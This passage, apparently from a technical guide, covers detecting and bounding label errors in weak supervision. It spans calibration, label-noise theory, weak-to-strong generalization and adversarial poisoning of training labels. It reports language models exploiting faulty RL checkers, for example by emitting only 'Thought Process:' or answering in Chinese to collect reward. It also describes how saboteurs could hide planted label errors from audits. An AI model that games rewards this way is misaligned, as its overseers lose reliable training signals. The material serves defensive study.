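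This weakness can make a multiaccurate estimate useless. *How Global Calibration Strengthens Multiaccuracy* (Casacuberta, Gopalan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which some rule in F predicts a balanced yes-or-no label with 75% accuracy, but no prediction derived from a particular multiaccurate estimate beats chance. If a multiaccurate estimate is also *calibrated*, meaning that its predicted rates match actual rates over the whole population, then thresholding it at one half predicts about as well as the best rule in F, or better.

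Adding calibration to multiaccuracy requires little extra computation. With a tolerance of 0.1 and a learner whose rules have a correlation of 0.1 with the labels, multiaccuracy takes on the order of 100 calls to the learner, with or without calibration, while full multicalibration takes on the order of a million. A team that fits an error predictor by ordinary regression should therefore also recalibrate it, which standard software can do.

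Multicalibration leads to a *partition theorem*, which Hébert-Johnson, Kim, Reingold and Rothblum proved in 2018. For any pattern of errors, any family F and any tolerance ε, there is a way to divide the data into a number of parts proportional to 1/ε such that, in every part P above a chosen minimum size,

|E[f(x) · (e(x) − v_P) | x in P]| ≤ ε for every f in F,

where v_P is the error rate in that part. The minimum can be low enough that the smaller parts contain almost none of the data. The rule that assigns items to parts is also simple relative to F, since it combines a number of tests proportional to 1/ε². Neither number depends on the size of the dataset or on how complicated the cause of the errors is.

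In outline, the construction starts with the same predicted error rate for every item. Whenever a test in F picks out a group for which the predictions are off, the construction adjusts them in that group. Each adjustment reduces the average squared error of the predictions by at least a fixed amount, so the process must stop after a limited number of steps. Merging items with nearly equal predictions keeps the number of parts small.

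Within each sizeable part, every test in F gives about the same result as it would if each item in that part were mislabeled independently and with the same probability. The running example has three such parts: slice A, slice B and the remaining items, 8% of which have wrong labels. Whether the last part divides further depends on the cause of its errors and on the tests in F.

| What decides the errors among the 90,000 items | Tests that find nothing | Tests that divide the items | Result |
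|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | All tests | None | No division |
| A hidden attribute | Groups formed from the embedding | Groups that use the attribute | 9,000 items at 80%, 81,000 at 0% |
| Exclusive-or of two attributes | Single attributes | Pairs of attributes | 45,000 items at 16%, 45,000 at 0% |
| Parity of five attributes | Groups that use up to four attributes | Parities of five attributes | 45,000 items at 16%, 45,000 at 0% |

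### What "diffuse" errors are

The partition theorem shows that once the data are divided finely enough, the tests in F can't distinguish any errors, whatever their cause, from coin flips. A thorough search therefore normally ends with an even error rate, which isn't a sign that the errors are random. People tend to call leftover errors "diffuse" when no search finds a pattern in them, but on its own that word conveys little about whether the errors have structure.

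It is more useful to report the tests and the tolerance, as in "No group defined by one or two of these 40 attributes scores above 0.02." A colleague can check this and extend it to groups defined by three attributes. The tolerance matters because small groups can fall below it even when every item in them is mislabeled. A group of 900 mislabeled items out of 90,000 would score only 0.01 × 0.92, or about 0.009.

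Searching a richer family F may still reveal structure, as searching pairs of attributes does in the exclusive-or example. Adding neural networks or more embeddings also enriches F, but every enrichment requires more gold labels or more computation.

For a given family, theory also limits how well the tests can predict the errors that remain. Take all 7,200 wrong items in the 8% part and draw 7,200 correct ones at random. Casacuberta, Dwork and Vadhan prove that no test in F can tell the two halves apart with an accuracy above

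½ + ε / (2v(1 − v)),

where v is the error rate in the part. They call such a collection a *hardcore set*, after a 1995 theorem by Russell Impagliazzo. That theorem applied only to functions that are hard to predict in the first place. Casacuberta, Dwork and Vadhan show that every yes-or-no function has a hardcore set in each sizeable part, provided the part contains both answers.

When errors are rare, this guarantee requires a very small ε. With v = 0.08 and ε = 0.001, no test exceeds 50.7%. With ε = 0.02, the limit is about 64%, so there could still be a pattern that the team could use. The tolerance of 2 percentage points in the parity example is therefore too loose to show that the errors are unpredictable.

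Even a family that includes every test a computer can run in reasonable time can miss a cause that is simple to write down. A *pseudorandom function* is a short program with a secret key. If it is as secure as cryptographers assume, no efficient test can distinguish its outputs from random ones without the key. Suppose the supervisor mislabels an item exactly when the function's output for that item falls in the lowest 8% of possible values. Anyone with the key could predict every error, but without it the errors would look just like those in the chance world. An ordinary supervisor wouldn't behave this way, though a saboteur could choose such a rule. Tests can therefore show that certain methods fail to predict an error, but they can't establish that it is a chance error.

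### What weak labels alone cannot reveal

Every test so far relies on gold labels. A team with 100,000 weak labels and only 1,000 gold ones might hope that the number of weak labels could make up for the shortage of gold ones.

A learner can overcome simple kinds of label noise. If every label has the same chance of being wrong, and that chance is below one half, a learner with enough weak labels can still find the best classifier. Methods also exist for noise that depends only on the true label, for example when the supervisor mislabels 20% of the yes answers and 5% of the no answers. Many of these methods estimate the error rates from *anchor points*, which are inputs whose true label is certain.

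Im and Grigas (2023), in *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise*, prove that this is impossible in general if the chance of an error depends on both the input and its true label. Their proof uses only three kinds of input. The true answer is always yes for the first kind and always no for the second, so both are anchor points. For the third kind, the true answer varies, and there are two possible worlds:

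| Third kind of input | True answer is yes | What the supervisor gets wrong | Weak label is yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| World 1 | 62.5% | 20% of the yes answers | 50% |
| World 2 | 37.5% | 20% of the no answers | 50% |

The weak labels have the same distribution in both worlds, so collecting more of them does not help. The anchor points do not help either, because the error rate on one kind of input does not determine the rate on another. The best prediction for the third kind is yes in World 1 and no in World 2, and a learner without gold labels can only guess. A wrong guess adds 25 mistakes per 100 inputs of this kind.

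Let ρ be an upper limit on the sum of the error rates for yes and for no at any input. Im and Grigas show that for every learning method and any number of weak labels, there is a case in which the expected error rate exceeds the best possible one by at least ρ/16. In the example, ρ could be as low as 0.2. In their own construction, they set it to twice the error rate, so ρ = 0.4 and the bound is 2.5 percentage points.

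They also prove that training on the weak labels without any correction has an excess error of at most a constant times ρ, plus a term that goes to zero as the dataset grows. More elaborate methods can therefore improve on this by at most a constant factor in the worst case, unless they use gold labels or make further assumptions about the noise.

*Label Noise* (2024) extends the lower bound to problems with K classes. If the weak labels carry too little information about the truth on a fraction ε of the inputs, the worst-case unavoidable excess error is (1 − 1/K) · ε, the same as from guessing blindly on those inputs. With ten classes and a tenth of the inputs affected, that is 9 percentage points.

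Noise that depends on the input but not on its true label is an exception if the error rate is below one half at every input. The more common weak label at each input is then correct, so the best classifier for the weak labels is also the best for the true ones. The hidden group in the running example does not meet this condition, because its error rate is 80%. Someone who saw only the weak labels could not distinguish it from 9,000 items with the opposite true labels and an error rate of 20%.

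## What a strong student learns from each kind of error

A team that can't find out what its leftover errors depend on may still be able to work out how much harm they do. The weak labels are usually meant for training a stronger model, and that training removes some errors, reproduces others and can add new ones.

### An idealized student

Suppose a student sorts its training items into large sets whose members it can't tell apart, and all the items in a set have the same true label. For each set, the student learns the more common weak label and applies it to every member.

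In the chance world of the running example, about 8% of the weak labels in each set are wrong. Most are right, so the student correctly labels all 90,000 items outside the two slices, including the 7,200 that the supervisor got wrong. This is like taking the majority of several labels for one item, except that the student pools the labels of many similar items. It can therefore correct even mistakes that the supervisor would repeat if it labeled the same item again, as long as they are scattered.

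In the hidden-attribute world, the result depends on whether the student can recognize the 9,000 items in the hidden group. If it can't, it spreads them over its sets, 8% of the labels in each set are wrong, and it again learns the correct labels. If it can, it puts them in sets of their own, where 80% of the labels are wrong, and learns the wrong label for all 9,000, including the 1,800 that the supervisor labeled correctly.

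| Situation | Wrong labels within a set | Student's error rate on the 90,000 items |
|---|---|---|
| Chance errors | 8% in every set | 0% |
| Hidden group that the student can't recognize | 8% in every set | 0% |
| Hidden group that the student recognizes | 80% in the group, 0% elsewhere | 10% |
| Student that memorizes every label | Each item is its own set | 8% |

The supervisor's error rate is 8%, so the student in the third row is worse than its supervisor. Someone who placed 7,200 errors deliberately could push the student's error rate to almost 16% by making just over half of the labels wrong in as many sets as possible.

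This student learns the wrong labels for a set of items only when more than half of the set's labels are wrong. The exclusive-or pattern has an error rate of 16% in half of the items, so it wouldn't mislead the student even if the student recognized it. Slice B wouldn't mislead the student either, because 40% of its labels are wrong. In slice A, 60% are wrong, so the student would get all 4,000 items wrong. Inverting the labels in slice A only lowers their error rate to 40%, but that is enough for the student to learn the right label for every item.

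The harm from a group with mostly wrong labels therefore depends on both the search embedding and the student:

| | Student represents the attribute | Student does not represent it |
|---|---|---|
| Search embedding records it | The team can find and correct the slice before training | The team can find the slice, but the student would have outvoted the errors anyway |
| Search embedding does not record it | The search finds nothing and the student learns the errors | The search finds nothing and the student outvotes the errors |

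Errors that form no cluster are dangerous when they depend on an attribute that the student represents but the search embedding does not. The earlier comparison of error predictors can reveal this case. If the student's activations predict the errors and the search embedding doesn't, the student could probably learn them. The team should then check the gold-labeled items with the highest predicted error. If more than half of their weak labels are wrong, the student is likely to learn the wrong answer for similar items.

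This calculation makes several assumptions that real training violates. It assumes that the student recognizes an attribute either completely or not at all, learns each set separately, and doesn't memorize individual labels. It also assumes that the mix of items stays the same, from the supervisor's training data to the data on which the team will use the student.

### Experiments with errors of known structure

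In an appendix to their study, Burns and colleagues tested how the structure of the errors affects what a student learns. They measured success by the *performance gap recovered*,

(student's accuracy − supervisor's accuracy) / (ceiling − supervisor's accuracy),

where the ceiling is the accuracy of the same student trained on correct labels. In one of their experiments with images, the supervisor was AlexNet, an old image classifier with an accuracy of 56.6%. A student built on a newer vision model reached 64.2% with AlexNet's labels and 74.9% with correct ones, so it recovered 41.5% of the gap. The idealized student recovers the whole gap in the chance world. If it recognizes the hidden group, the figure is −25%, because its accuracy is 90%, the supervisor's is 92% and the ceiling is 100%.

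The appendix begins with errors that the student can reproduce exactly. Burns and colleagues trained linear classifiers on a language model's internal representation of SciQ, a set of science questions. Each supervisor received only the first k numbers of the representation, while the student received all of them and could therefore compute anything the supervisor could. The supervisors trained on 10,000 items and then labeled another 13,000 for the student. The student was hardly more accurate than its supervisor. On test items, it agreed with the supervisor considerably more often than the supervisor was right, so it had learned many of the errors.

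They then replaced the supervisor's errors with the same number of random ones, and the student became much more accurate than its labels. In a third version, they added random errors to the labels of a supervisor that used 300 features. The student ended up about as accurate as that supervisor's original labels, having removed the random errors and kept the supervisor's own.

The next experiment used full language models and six sets of weak labels with identical accuracy. One set came from a real weak model. For the others, Burns and colleagues started from the correct labels and flipped:

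- random items;
- the items with the longest prompts;
- the items with the shortest prompts;
- the items on which the strong model, trained on correct labels, was least confident;
- the items on which that model was most confidently correct.

The recovered gap and the course of training both varied widely between the six sets. With errors from a real weak model, students often improved at first and later began to learn the errors. They learned the errors much faster when the longest prompts had the wrong labels, presumably because prompt length is easy to represent. With random errors, students often kept improving throughout training.

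Finally, they made imitation trivial by stating the weak label in each prompt as the user's opinion. The average fraction of the gap recovered fell from about 0.2 to 0.002 ± 0.003. A training method that rewards the student for making confident predictions of its own recovered about 0.8 of the gap on the original tasks but only 0.046 ± 0.108 on the modified ones.

This last case is extreme, but Burns and colleagues see it as a warning. Their strongest students copied the supervisor's mistakes less than smaller students did, possibly because the students had no features that predicted a small model's mistakes. They expect future models to represent human behavior well, which would make human mistakes easier to copy. A team that uses a crowd as its weak supervisor should therefore be cautious about results from small-model supervisors.

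### Tipping points

The 50% threshold is a special case of a more general result. Oyen, Hengartner and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution*, calculate how many wrong labels a classifier can tolerate before it starts to learn the wrong answer. Suppose there are c classes and a share ε of the labels is wrong. If a wrong label is equally likely to be any of the other classes, the correct label remains the most common one as long as

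1 − ε > ε / (c − 1), or equivalently ε < (c − 1) / c.

The tipping point is 90% for 10 classes and 99.9% for 1,000. If the wrong labels for each class fall in only s of the other classes, the tipping point is s / (s + 1). A supervisor whose wrong labels for each class all fall in one other class therefore has a tipping point of 50%, however many classes there are. The tipping point is also always 50% with yes-or-no labels.

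Oyen and colleagues trained small neural networks on artificial data with up to ten partly overlapping classes. Accuracy on correctly labeled test items stayed high until the noise reached roughly the predicted tipping point, then fell steeply.

Errors that depended on the input did damage at much lower error rates. The most harmful pattern mislabeled items far from the class boundary, where the correct answer is clear, as the most plausible wrong class. It lowered accuracy significantly when only 10% or 20% of the labels were wrong. The tipping point applies separately to each region the student can distinguish, so concentrated errors can pass it in one region while the overall error rate is low, as they do in the hidden group.

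Mistakes on ambiguous items are less harmful, because they mostly shift a boundary that already exists. A supervisor that confidently mislabels one kind of clear-cut item can create a new boundary in the wrong place. A team therefore can't use random label flips to judge how well its training tolerates errors. Oyen and colleagues call evaluations "optimistic" when they ignore how label errors depend on an item's features. They also found that several training methods designed for noisy labels lost accuracy when the errors depended on the input.

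### What disagreement with the weak labels reveals

A trained student usually disagrees with some of the weak labels. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, connect this disagreement, which they call *misfit*, to the student's improvement over its supervisor. Under certain conditions,

student's error ≤ supervisor's error − misfit,

where each term is an average squared difference. The student's error compares its predictions with the truth, the supervisor's error compares the weak labels with the truth, and the misfit compares the student's predictions with the weak labels.

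In the proof, each possible labeling function is a point, and the squared distance between two points is the average squared difference between the two functions. The functions that the student can learn form a set, and training selects the one closest to the weak supervisor. If the set contains the true function and is convex, meaning that it contains every mixture of any two of its members, then the triangle formed by the supervisor, the student and the truth has an angle of at least 90 degrees at the student. By the Pythagorean theorem, the squared distance from the supervisor to the truth is at least the sum of the other two squared distances.

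The running example satisfies these conditions if yes is coded as 1 and no as 0, and the student predicts the average weak label in each set. In the chance world, it predicts 0.92 for items whose true answer is yes and 0.08 for the rest. If it recognizes the hidden group, it predicts 0.2 for the yes items in that group and 0.8 for the no items.

| Situation | Supervisor's squared error | Misfit | Student's squared error | Error rate after rounding to yes or no |
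|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance errors, or a hidden group the student can't recognize | 0.080 | 0.0736 | 0.0064 | 0% |
| Hidden group that the student recognizes | 0.080 | 0.016 | 0.064 | 10% |

The inequality is exact in both rows. In the second row, the student's squared error is a fifth lower than the supervisor's, but its error rate after rounding is higher than the supervisor's 8%. When the true answer is yes, a prediction of 0.2 has a slightly lower squared error than a weak label that is wrong 80% of the time, but it rounds to no, which is wrong every time. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that a student will be more accurate than its supervisor on yes-or-no questions.

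The misfit is still useful because a team can measure it without gold labels. The team should measure it on weakly labeled items that the student has not trained on, since a student that memorized its training labels would have no misfit on them. Measured by yes-or-no answers, the student disagrees with 8% of the weak labels in the first row and 2% in the second. If the audit estimates the supervisor's error rate at 8% and the student disagrees with far fewer than 8% of the labels, the student must have inherited many of the errors. A high misfit is harder to interpret because the student may disagree with correct labels.

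Charikar and colleagues found that the gain closely matched the misfit in experiments on synthetic and real data. But the guarantee weakens quickly if the student can't represent the true function exactly. If the best function it can learn has a squared error of ε, the bound includes an extra term proportional to √ε. For ε = 0.01, this term is on the order of 0.1, which is more than the supervisor's total error in the example. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) also notes that such analyses typically ignore the statistical dependence that training creates between student and supervisor.

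A team with gold labels can check more directly by comparing the student and the supervisor on gold-labeled items that were not in the student's training data. If the idealized student recognized the hidden group, it would be wrong on 90 of the 900 audited items and the supervisor on 72. These totals are fairly close, but the student would repeat all 72 of the supervisor's errors and make 18 more, and chance would almost never produce such a one-sided result. The student's errors would also be easier to explain than the supervisor's, because they would be exactly the members of the hidden group.

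### Which errors pass from supervisor to student

Xue, Li and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, predict the inherited errors from the internal representations of the two models. Let y be the list of true labels for n training items. Let P_w be an operation that keeps the part of such a list that the weak model can express using the main components of its representation, and let P_s be the same for the student. They show that the average squared difference between a student trained on weak labels and the same student trained on correct ones is approximately

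‖P_s (I − P_w) y‖² / n.

The identity I leaves the list unchanged, so (I − P_w) y is the part of the truth that the weak model can't express. P_s keeps whatever the student can express of that part. The student therefore falls short where it can express a distinction that the supervisor can't.

In the paper's simplest example, the weak model's input is the true answer mixed with random noise, and its squared error is 0.4. Of this, 0.16 lies in a direction that the student uses for its predictions, and the other 0.24 comes from the noise, which has no counterpart in the student's main features. The student fits the weak labels in its training data almost perfectly, but its error on new items is 0.16 because it memorizes the noise with features that have almost no effect on those items.

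Searching for slices in the supervisor's representation worked well in the SpotCheck experiments, where the classifiers had been trained to make their mistakes. If a supervisor errs because it doesn't represent an attribute at all, its representation won't reveal the pattern. The student's representation is a better place to search, and it also determines which errors the student can learn.

The formula gives a label-free score based on how much P_s and I − P_w overlap. Xue and colleagues tested it with 150 small models that supervised a larger one on predicting properties of molecules. They also tested it on language tasks, with 22 supervisors for one strong embedding model and 28 for the language model Qwen-7B. The score correlated strongly with the student's error, even for Qwen-7B. They fine-tuned that model in full, although the theory covers only linear training on a fixed representation.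 The score requires access to the supervisor's representation, so it can't be used when the supervisor is a crowd or a set of rules. It also depends on two settings that someone has to choose.

Li and Cai generalize the idea to several supervisors and show that a supervisor's accuracy doesn't determine its value to a student. In the simplest version of their theory, the student can represent some directions of variation in the labels and not others. The supervisor's error e splits into a part Pe that the student can represent and a part Qe that it can't. If A is the squared error of the student when trained on correct labels, then

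student's squared error = A + ‖Pe‖².

The student inherits Pe in full and removes Qe completely. In their two-world example, A is 2 and the supervisors' average squared error is 5 in both worlds:

| | Error the student can represent | Error it can't represent | Supervisors' error | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World 1 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 2 + 1 = 3 |
| World 2 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 2 + 4 = 6 |

Training produces a student that is better than its supervisors in World 1 and worse than them in World 2. A team that knew only its supervisors' accuracy could not tell which world it was in.

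More unlabeled data would not show whether to train on a given supervisor's labels. In a second example, Li and Cai construct two worlds in which the inputs, the labels from two supervisors and the resulting students are all identical, and only the unseen truth differs. Training on the first supervisor's labels raises the squared error by 1 in one world and lowers it by 3 in the other. Without gold labels, any rule for deciding whether to train on that supervisor is wrong at least half the time in one of the two worlds.

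A team needs relatively few gold labels to choose how much weight to give each supervisor. With m supervisors and n gold labels, the expected loss from choosing imperfect weights is at most proportional to (m − 1)/n. This bound doesn't depend on the number of features in the student's representation. Three supervisors and 200 gold labels would give 2/200, or 1% of the variance that sets the bound's scale.

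The theory covers squared error and a linear student trained with the same settings for every supervisor. It applies to full fine-tuning only as far as a linear approximation holds. In a simulation with structured errors, the rank correlation between a supervisor's accuracy and its value to the student was 0.34, compared with 0.70 when the errors had no preferred direction. All the experiments are synthetic, and Li and Cai leave open how often accuracy and value diverge in practice.

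Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Strong Model?*, study linear models trained by stochastic gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a model a few examples at a time. They trace part of a supervisor's error to randomness in its training and the rest to the limits of its features. The student can filter out much of the first part and come close to what the supervisor would have learned under ideal training, but it can't filter out errors that result from a mismatch between the supervisor's features and the task. This fits the SciQ experiment, in which the student removed the added random errors but did no better than the original supervisor.

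### How real training differs

Large neural networks can memorize individual labels, which the idealized student never does. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) groups earlier explanations of the student's advantage into greater capacity, heavier or different regularization (a penalty on complicated solutions), and early stopping, which ends training before the student has fully learned the supervisor's errors.

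*From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) analyzes a simple neural network that learns from a linear supervisor. Each item contains easy clues to its class, hard clues or both. The supervisor can't use the hard clues, so it does no better than guessing on items that have only those. With plenty of data, the student's accuracy can depend on when training stops. The student first learns to classify nearly all new items correctly while still disagreeing with many weak labels, but if training continues until it fits every label, its error rises almost to the supervisor's level. With less data, the student fits all the labels, and the amount of data determines whether it still does well on new items.

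The student succeeds on the hard items because it learns from all the sets together. On items with both kinds of clues, the supervisor mostly gives the right label by using the easy clues, and the student learns from these items what the hard clues mean. It can then classify items that have only hard clues, even though half of their weak labels are wrong.

The same mechanism could partly protect a real student from the hidden group. The student learns a general rule from the other 81,000 items that also gives the right answer for the group, so it has to learn an exception to get the group wrong. The predicted 10% error rate is therefore most likely if the exception is easy to represent, the group is large and training is long. The longest-prompt experiment had an exception of this kind, and students learned it quickly.

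Real data can also violate the assumption of a constant mix of items. Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, study tasks with a minority group, such as pictures of cows that are not in a pasture. The supervisor's representation mixes up the animal and the background more than the student's does. If the minority's share is the same in the supervisor's training data and in the data the supervisor labels, the student always outperforms the supervisor given enough weak labels. If the shares differ, the student can fail to do so even with unlimited weak labels, and its gain tends to shrink as the squared difference between the shares grows.

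The proof is for linear regression, but experiments with ten pairs of models on Waterbirds and other image benchmarks supported the result. A team should therefore compare the data its supervisor learned the task from with the data the supervisor labels. If a small model learned from one hospital's scans and then labels another's, errors related to an unrecorded attribute, such as scanner type, may be harder for the student to overcome.

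### Language models that learn from faulty checkers

Much of the recent evidence on language models comes from *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*. The model answers questions, a checker rewards the answers it accepts, and training makes rewarded answers more likely. The checker may be another language model, a set of tests for code, or a program that compares the answer with an answer key. It acts as a weak supervisor whose labels are "correct" and "incorrect".

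Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, review 58 studies of faulty checkers and conclude that the structure of the errors matters more than their rate. For random errors, the strength of the learning signal is proportional to

J = 1 − (share of wrong answers accepted) − (share of right answers rejected).

If the checker gives the opposite verdict 40% of the time, J is 0.2, and learning should be slower but still go in the right direction. In one study, Qwen2.5-7B improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark when researchers flipped the rewards for 40% of the questions, and reached 75.9% with correct rewards. At 50%, J is zero and the model learned nothing, which matches the tipping point for yes-or-no labels. But the performance of Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%, so the theory isn't reliable for every model.

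Errors that depend on a recognizable property of the answer can do far more damage. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) tested such errors in controlled experiments on arithmetic tasks. With a correct checker, the model answered 85.6% of the questions correctly. When the checker wrongly accepted answers containing the word "python", accuracy fell to 0.6%. When the trigger was instead the opening word "Certainly", accuracy leveled off at 64.3%. The model did not learn to exploit a trigger that worked only half the time. The damage depended on how much reward the trigger brought and how often the model used it at the start of training.

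The harm is greater in reinforcement learning than with a fixed dataset because the student produces the items itself. The hidden group in the running example always has 9,000 members, but a student in reinforcement learning can give more and more answers that have the property until nearly all of them do. This happened with a real language-model judge that tended to accept any answer beginning like a chain of reasoning. After training, 94% of the student's outputs consisted of the words "Thought Process:". False rejections have similar effects. When a checker rejected correct answers in English, the student learned to answer in Chinese.

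A student loses less accuracy from errors that it can't cause by changing its answer. One team replaced reference answers with mistakes typical of the model in training. Average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the reference answers were wrong and by 9.8 points when all were. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examines errors that occur naturally in a published set of code tests and persist from one training round to the next. With the leaky tests that Gupta and Joshi describe, incorrect programs that passed inflated the training reward by 8.4 points, but accuracy on separate tests hardly changed.

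Of the 46 reviewed studies that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family, mostly on mathematics. Qwen results can be misleading, because random rewards raised one Qwen model's score on a mathematics benchmark by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse with random rewards. Researchers disagree about why the Qwen model improved, and one explanation is that it had already seen many of the benchmark's questions. A team that tests how its own student responds to wrong labels should therefore use questions published after the student's original training, and include a comparison run with random labels.

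## Errors placed deliberately

The errors of a small model or a faulty checker are accidents. In the planted world of the running example, a saboteur chose the 7,200 wrong labels outside the slices, knowing the team would look for clusters. The saboteur could be one annotator, several working together, a labeling contractor, or whoever trained the model used as the weak supervisor.

It is safest to assume that the saboteur knows the team's embedding, clustering method and training procedure. Even then, the saboteur can change only some of the labels and can't know the outcome of random choices the team hasn't made yet, which limits the damage.

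A search that finds no slice is weak evidence against sabotage. The miss rates from benchmarks such as SpotCheck come from slices that nobody was trying to hide, so they don't show how often a search would miss one that someone had hidden on purpose.

### How much damage a share of bad data can do

Learning theorists use four main models of corrupted training data. In the table below, η is the share of corrupted examples. The last three columns give the lowest error rate that a learner can guarantee with unlimited data and computing time, if it can represent the true rule.

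| Model | Who selects the examples | What changes | Fixed answers | Fixed answers, η = 8% | Randomized answers, η = 8% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | Chance | The label flips | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Adversarial labels | The adversary | The label flips | 2η | 16% | 8% |
| Malicious noise | Chance | The adversary replaces item and label | η/(1 − η) | 8.7% | 4.3% |
| Nasty noise | The adversary | The adversary replaces item and label | 2η | 16% | 12% |

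Michael Kearns showed that any family of rules that can be learned from estimated frequencies, without examining individual examples, can also be learned when each label is flipped at random with probability below one half.

Kearns and Li's *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors* proves the bound for malicious noise. Whatever its method and however much data it has, a learner can reach an error rate of ε only if the malicious share of its examples is below ε/(1 + ε). For 90% accuracy (ε = 0.1), that limit is 0.1/1.1, or about 9%. Solving for ε gives the formula in the table.

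*PAC learning with nasty noise* (Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz, 2002) introduced the strongest model, in which the adversary sees the whole dataset before deciding which examples to replace. The paper proves that no algorithm can get its error below 2η, and that with enough examples a learner can come arbitrarily close to 2η for any family of rules with a finite VC dimension.

Both bounds come from ties between yes and no labels. Suppose all 14,400 items in a region, 16% of the 90,000 outside the slices, have the same true answer. An adversary who can change 7,200 labels can flip half of the region's labels, leaving equal numbers of yes and no. The labels would be split the same way if the true answer were the opposite, so a student that gives the whole region one answer has to guess, and a wrong guess mislabels all 14,400 items. The same kind of attack produced the idealized student's error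 rate of almost 16%.

Under malicious noise, the 7,200 examples the adversary replaces are chosen at random, so it can't target the correct labels in the region and has to offset them with invented examples. If 7,200 of the 82,800 untouched examples are from the region, 7,200 invented examples with the opposite label produce a tie. The region then makes up 7,200/82,800 of the real data, or 8.7%.

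The four models therefore don't form a strict order. An adversary who can only flip labels, but chooses which ones, does more damage than one who can invent examples but only at randomly chosen positions in the sample. Weak supervision usually resembles the label-flipping model, because the team supplies the items and the supervisor only labels them.

A student that tosses a coin for each item in the tied region gets only half of them wrong, whichever answer is true. Blanc (2026) proves in *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* that randomized answers lower the best possible error to η for adversarial labels, half of η/(1 − η) for malicious noise and 1.5η for nasty noise. The 2η limit of Bshouty and colleagues therefore holds only for learners that give fixed answers. Blanc adds that fixed answers can do about as well as randomized ones unless a single input makes up a large share of the data.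 The 16% limit thus applies to students that can't tell the items in the region apart.

Learners with limited computing time can do much worse. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (Blanc, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compares how much of each kind of noise efficient learners can tolerate when the distribution of inputs is fixed. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, some problems are efficiently learnable with malicious noise at a certain rate, but no efficient learner reaches 51% accuracy on them with nasty noise at a hundredth of that rate. The gap largely disappears if the learner has to work for every distribution of inputs.

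### What a few trusted labels change

One gold label from the tied region shows which answer is right. A randomly chosen gold label has a 16% chance of falling there, so the chance that 30 of them all miss it is about 0.5%. If the team has trained two candidate students, it can use gold labels more efficiently by buying them for items on which the students disagree.

Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant (2016) generalize this idea in *Learning from Untrusted Data*. They assume that a share α of the data is honest and that the rest could be anything. If α is one half or less, the rest can look like honest data that supports a different answer. A learner may still be able to produce a short list of candidate answers, at least one of which is nearly right. In what they call *semi-verified learning*, the learner then uses a small set of verified examples to choose from the list. Choosing among m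 candidates takes a number of verified examples roughly proportional to log m, so doubling the list adds only a constant number of examples.

The list can be short because bad data that would shift the answer a lot look different enough from the honest data to be separated, and the remaining bad data can shift it only slightly. The guarantees cover convex problems, such as estimating an average, but not the training of neural networks. *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025) notes that earlier algorithms produced only rough candidates, so even the best one on the list could be inaccurate.

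*Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* (Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar, 2016) deals directly with crowds as weak supervisors. It shows how a manager can find the best items in a large collection even if most raters are dishonest and work together. The manager assigns items at random and limits both the number of items per rater and the number of raters per item. The manager then rates a few random items personally after the crowd has finished, so dishonest raters can't adapt to those ratings.

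The reliable raters roughly agree, so they form one large group. If they make up 30% of the crowd, there can be at most three separate groups of that size, and the manager can use their own ratings to tell which one to trust. Two raters rarely rate the same items, so the algorithm first estimates the missing ratings. If the crowd grows in proportion to the collection, neither the manager nor any rater has to do more work.

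This method groups raters instead of items, so its guarantee holds no matter which items the dishonest raters rate falsely. But the guarantee covers only average quality, so a few false ratings can still get through.

In *A Data Prism*, Meister and Valiant (2017) ask how small the reliable share of a crowd can be. Suppose each rater answers two yes-or-no questions, so there are four possible pairs of answers. If more than a quarter of the raters give the correct pair, at least one other pair must come from less than a quarter of them and can be ruled out. Enough exclusions leave only a few possible solutions to the full set of questions, and verified answers can be used to choose among them.

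In general, if each rater answers r questions and reliable raters err at rate p, their share must exceed

1 / (2 − 2p)^r.

If each rater answers ten questions, the threshold is one reliable rater in 1,024 when reliable raters make no errors, and about one in 445 when they err 8% of the time. At or below the threshold, the other raters can make every combination of answers equally common, so the data contain no information about which answers are correct.

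This result shows what is possible in principle, but a team couldn't apply it directly. With n items and r questions per rater, the method needs on the order of n^r raters, which is 10 billion for 100,000 items even at two questions each. The number of verified answers it needs doesn't depend on n, but for the fast algorithm it grows like 4^r, a factor of about a million at ten questions per rater.

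### What a random audit still guarantees

A random gold audit works as well against a saboteur as against accidents, provided the team draws the sample after the labels are fixed. Every set of 1,000 items is then equally likely to be drawn. The number of wrong labels in the sample depends on chance and on how many labels are wrong in total, but not on where they are. The saboteur's placement of errors therefore can't bias the estimated error rate, and the usual confidence intervals still apply, including the rule of three for a sample without errors.

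The guarantee has several conditions:

- The team must be able to show that nobody changed the labels after the draw. It can store a cryptographic hash of the label file beforehand, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone edits a label.
- Nobody who can influence the weak labels may know or predict which items the team will sample.
- The gold labels must come from people whom the saboteur can't influence, and who don't see the weak labels.
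- Labels that arrive later need a new sample.

An audit can easily miss rare errors. Suppose 100 of 100,000 labels are wrong and the team buys 1,000 gold labels. Each wrong label has a 99% chance of staying out of the sample, so the chance of missing all of them is about 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%. For a 95% chance of catching at least one, the team would need about 2,950 gold labels. If only 10 labels were wrong, it would need about 25,900.

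That calculation assumes that every other label is right. In the running example, 100 planted errors would raise the overall error rate from 12% to 12.1%, while the audit's interval extends about 2 points on either side of its estimate. The audit might well include a planted error, but the team would have no reason to single it out from the 120 or so others.

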